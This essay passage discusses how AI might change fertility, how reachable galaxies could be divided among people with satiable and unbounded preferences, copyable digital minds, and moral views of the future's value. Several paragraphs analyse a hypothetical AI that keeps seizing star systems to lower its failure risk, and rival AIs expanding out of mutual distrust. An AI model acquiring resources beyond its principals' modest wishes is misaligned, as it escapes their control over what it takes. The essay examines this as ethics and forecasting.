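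People who say today that they want two children expect to live about eighty years and raise one family. Without ageing, a couple who lived for thousands of years might miss having young children and start again. If every couple raised two children per century, the population would double every century, the rate Hanson predicted from natural selection. Long lives could also slow growth. If people remained fertile and waited until they were 100 to have their three children, 300 years would bring three generations of growth instead of ten, and the last generation would be about 3 times as large as the first instead of 35 times.

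The calculations also depend on each child having two parents, because one child currently counts towards the number that both the mother and the father want. If AI made it easy to raise a child alone, and everyone wanted 1.5 children of their own, there would be 1.5 children per person instead of per couple. The population would then grow as fast as it does when women have three children each.

### What AI would do to the cost of children and the wish for them

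In the small model of three parents, the main cost of a child was the earnings a parent gave up to care for it. AI could reduce that cost by looking after children or by doing the paid work parents would otherwise have done. If the profits from automation went to everyone, people would also have a great deal of unearned wealth. As with a very cheap nanny, the logarithmic and scale-seeking parents would then have enormous families, while the satiable parent would still stop at two.

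Such an economy would be a better test of preferences than any lottery. People would receive the money before choosing careers and partners, and their neighbours would be rich too, so the habits of a poorer society would eventually stop holding them back. Going by the lottery results, the response would be modest. An elasticity of 0.15 implies that ten times the resources would raise fertility from 1.5 to 2.1, while the elasticity of 0.06 that fits billionaires implies a rise to 1.7. Neither estimate accounts for cheaper childcare or a change in what people regard as a normal family.

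The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, considers a world in which robots do all the work and everyone lives like a billionaire, except for scarce luxuries such as oceanfront homes. He can imagine fertility falling even further because people have so many "fun toys" to play with. He can also imagine technology making children cheap and enjoyable to raise, and large families becoming the centre of life for people who no longer have jobs. He says he has no idea which will happen.

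American billionaires have about three children each, which is some evidence of how large families would be if AI made everyone rich. If everyone had three, the population would reach 280 billion in ten generations. But billionaires are also richer than other people, and AI can't make everyone richer than everyone else. In the Swedish registers, only being richer than others was associated with larger families.

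Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more hopeful. The Mainstream (2026) reports that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to give people "more abundance, more time, more resources". He hopes that family and community will matter far more afterwards, and calls himself "extremely kid-pilled". On this view, people have small families partly because they lack time and support, and AGI would provide both.

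He also said on a podcast in July 2026 that people would be "much busier" after superintelligence than they expected, because they compete and raise their expectations whenever technology saves them effort, according to IBTimes UK's *Secretly We're Going to Be Happy*. That would work against this hope, since the hours that AI frees may go into new ambitions, including more ambitious ways of raising one or two children. OpenAI has separately proposed trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut. That shorter week would come from decisions by employers and governments more than from the technology itself.

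Parents' time could even become more expensive. In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, Cowen (2026) expects people to earn more for work that needs personal charm, or skilled hands in unpredictable places, as AI systems multiply and human populations shrink. A parent with such a job would lose more earnings than now by spending a year at home with a baby, although robot childcare might make that year unnecessary. A parent whose job had disappeared would lose no earnings by staying home.

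Better fertility treatment would help people who start late or can't conceive, but it would raise births only to the number people want. Almost a third of UNFPA's older respondents had fewer children than they wanted, though not necessarily because of infertility. Treatment that removed the biological deadline might also encourage people to wait longer, and some who wait change their minds.

AI's effect on the wish for children is harder to predict than its effect on their cost. An AI companion that is always patient and interested could take the place of a partner, or of the company that people seek in their children. AI could also introduce people to partners they would otherwise never have met. It will presumably create many new occupations and pastimes too, and in the model of Kolk and colleagues, a steady supply of new ways to live keeps fertility low. An AI that served its users' interests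 would not push them toward or away from having children, but a company that profits from their attention might prefer that they not spend it on a baby.

### Dividing the galaxies

If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get two and a half. Someone who wants three children, good health and an interesting life could not use a thousandth of that. A total utilitarian could use all of it, because they consider twice as many happy people twice as good.

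Two groups whose wishes differ this much can both get nearly everything they want. In an example from Forethought, most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the rest of the 20 billion galaxies, which they had little use for, to total utilitarians. If all 8 billion people kept equal shares and didn't trade, and one in a million were a total utilitarian, the utilitarians would have only 20,000 galaxies. By their standards, trade could make the future almost a million times better.

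It is less obvious what such a small group could offer in return. Forethought points to several differences that make trade possible. Some people care about the part of space they come from, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some want good things soon, and a distant galaxy delivers nothing for millions of years. Others dislike risk, and aliens may already have settled there. The utilitarians could therefore offer their share of the Milky Way and whatever they own that is useful now. Split among 8 billion sellers, those payments would be tiny, so the trade works only if the sellers have almost no use for distant galaxies and don't hold out for a better price.

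Some sellers may also have wishes they have not yet noticed. The person in the earlier example, who starts to spend on monuments only at 10,000 times present wealth, would gladly sell a galaxy today and regret it later. Forethought makes the same point about the timing of a bargain. People whose next wishes are linear in resources are easy to satisfy while they still lack ordinary comforts, and much harder once they have them. An AI acting for such a person would have to decide whether to sell the galaxy, as the person wants now, or keep it for what the person will want later.

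Resources left over once satiable preferences are met will tend to go to people with linear preferences, who may not be altruists. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would then make up about 1 percent of those competing for the galaxies. The other 99 percent might want shrines, collections or copies of themselves. Most of the universe could therefore go to people with linear preferences and still contain hardly anyone, since someone who collects galaxies, for example, may prefer them empty.

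Trade among people with linear preferences tends to achieve less, because each of them could use every galaxy. They gain a lot only if one use of resources serves several wishes at once. In Forethought's example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that have both. Similarly, two people who each want as many descendants as possible can have the same descendants by starting a family together. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have no such option, even though their wishes look alike.

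Bargaining can also make things worse. Someone could threaten to create miserable minds unless the utilitarians gave up some of their galaxies. On many moral views suffering counts for more than happiness, so carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good from trade. A majority might also forbid the minority's plans, for example by banning digital people or making distant galaxies a permanent nature reserve. This would deprive the minority of nearly everything it wants, with little loss by the majority's own standards.

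In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest dividing resources between humans and digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers and might turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. If digital minds received 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds all of it. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything for humans, because 0.01 percent would still make them fantastically rich. If there were 20 billion galaxies to divide, humans would get two million.

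### Goals that a small share of resources can satisfy

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. A decent income for everyone is an example. The total view is insatiable, because more resources can always support more happy people. They argue that if the economy becomes vast, it matters enormously that the powerful devote some of it to other people's resource-satiable values, but little whether that share is 0.1 or 10 percent. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

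By their figures, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would fund a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person then alive. That growth would take only about six doublings.

But a value that can be satisfied for each person can become insatiable in total if the population grows. The guarantee's estimated cost assumes 7.6 billion people. If the population reached 280 billion and the economy did not grow, the same guarantee would cost about 185 percent of everything produced. A guarantee to each person stays cheap only while the population grows no faster than the economy.

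Minimal generosity also satisfies an insatiable value much less. Someone who wants every family to have a garden is fully satisfied with 0.1 percent of the universe if that is enough for the gardens, while a total utilitarian with the same share gets about a thousandth of what they want.

An AI with a satiable goal might still gather as many resources as it could. Suppose its only goal is to keep a hundred billion people safe and happy, and its chance of failure is 1/R if it controls R star systems. Expanding from a thousand systems to a million would cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million. Even when the AI has all it needs to support these people, each extra system makes them slightly more likely to survive an accident or an attack, so an AI that values nothing else has no reason to stop expanding.

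A little concern for others would be enough to stop the AI from expanding further. If it valued what other people could do with one star system at a trillionth of its main goal, it would stop at a million systems, because each additional system would reduce the risk by less than a trillionth. It would leave almost all of the at least 10^18 reachable stars to others.

AI that works for people with modest wishes could therefore expand through space without adding to the population. It would use the star systems it took for telescopes, defences and reserves rather than for housing families. If two such AIs distrusted each other, each might keep expanding because the other did, and neither would consider itself safe, even though the people they served wanted very little.

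### Minds that can be copied

People need about twenty years to raise a new adult, but a computer could copy a digital mind as soon as enough hardware was available. Shulman and Bostrom point out that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by Hanson that an economy run by digital copies of human brains could double every year or even every month. If the minds multiplied at the same rate, one of them would become 8.6 billion in 33 years with yearly doubling, or in 33 months with monthly doubling.

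Such growth doesn't require anyone to want a large population. If a digital worker earns more than its hardware costs, its owner makes money by running another copy. Wages would fall as the copies competed for work, until a worker earned only what its hardware cost, which might be far too little for a human to live on.

Most people's satiable wishes would not prevent a growing minority of digital minds from becoming the majority. If 99.99 percent of digital minds belong to owners who keep their numbers constant, and the owners of the remaining 0.01 percent double theirs every year, the growing group would become the majority after about 13 years. The human group in the earlier example took more than a century, even though it started at 1 percent.

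Saving has a slower effect of the same kind. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future as much as the present will invest more, and so come to own more. Someone with 1 percent of all wealth who reinvests a 5 percent annual return, while everyone else spends theirs, would own half of it after about 94 years. People whose wishes can be satisfied with limited wealth have little reason to compete for more.

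Digital minds could also need much less energy than humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as many months of life. If each of those minds had the same claim to a basic income as a human, they would soon exhaust the budget, and an equal payment to everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

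Bostrom and colleagues compare this with child support. Rich countries let people have as many children as they like, and the state helps parents who can't provide for them. That works because few people have very many children, but it would quickly collapse if anyone could create a million dependants in an afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that societies would have to either limit the creation of new minds, which they prefer, or risk vast numbers of them living on the bare minimum and working as hard as possible until someone shut them down.

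One possible limit would require whoever creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live well. Another would require a permit for each new mind, and the number of permits could rise with the economy. Voting would need a separate rule, because otherwise a party could win an election by copying its supporters. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that voters who create a new mind might have to share their vote with it, so that copying never increases a family's voting power.

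These limits may seem unfair to digital minds, since people have long regarded the freedom to have children as a basic right. Shulman and Bostrom reply with a thought experiment in which humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict its use, so similar limits on digital minds need not show prejudice against them. The reply is convincing on fairness, but someone would still have to enforce the limits everywhere, or copying would move to wherever the rules were weakest.

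This matters to the total view only if the minds are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. If AI could not be, a trillion digital workers would make up an enormous economy but would not add to the population that the total view counts.

### Easygoing and fussy views

If an AI left most of the universe unpopulated, whether that was a loss would depend on how much better the best future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best achievable one, and "fussy" if very few do. On an easygoing view, a hundred billion people living well around one star might be nearly the best outcome possible. The linear view is fussy, and on it that future would have almost none of the value of the best one, however happy its people were.

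On an easygoing view, not every small population is acceptable. If people had 1.5 children each until nobody was left, the future would fall far short on almost any view that values human life. The AI would need to keep a population going, by making larger families attractive or by letting people live much longer, but it would not need to fill the galaxy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the stakes with three simplified views. All three give extinction a value of 0 and the best achievable future a value of 1, but they give different values to a common-sense utopia and the worst achievable future. The table applies these values to two policies. The cautious policy has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and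 a 10 percent chance of the worst future.

| | No limit on good or bad (linear) | Limits on both good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia for certain | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cautious policy | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious policy | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

On the linear view, an AI should choose the ambitious policy, and nearly all the value of the cautious one comes from its small chance of the best future. If there are limits to both how good and how bad a future can be, it should choose the cautious policy, though the ambitious one is nearly as good. If only the good has a limit, the ambitious policy is disastrous, because its small chance of a very bad future outweighs everything else.

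An AI that was unsure which view was right would need a better method than averaging the values in the first row. The average gives a common-sense utopia a value of just over a half, but only because each view gives the best future a value of exactly 1. Astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this scoring, the discovery would have reduced the linear view's influence on choices between small, familiar outcomes about a billionfold, because each galaxy became a smaller part of the best achievable future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. The methods they consider more plausible assign higher stakes to the linear view, which gives it more influence on the decision.

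This uncertainty is another reason to divide the galaxies. People with easygoing views lose very little if others use distant galaxies without creating suffering there, while people with the linear view lose nearly everything if nobody uses them. Even an AI that served only the first group would have good reason not to make the universe's emptiness permanent, since its users might change their minds and others might offer something in exchange for galaxies those users did not need.

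A large population alone would not satisfy a fussy view either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as several factors multiplied together, such as its size and its people's happiness, freedom and variety. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03. A civilisation that had the largest possible population but scored 0.5 on each of the other four factors would reach about 0.06. An AI that filled every galaxy because its makers wanted as many descendants as possible could still lose most of what a total utilitarian hoped for if those descendants were less happy than the resources allowed.
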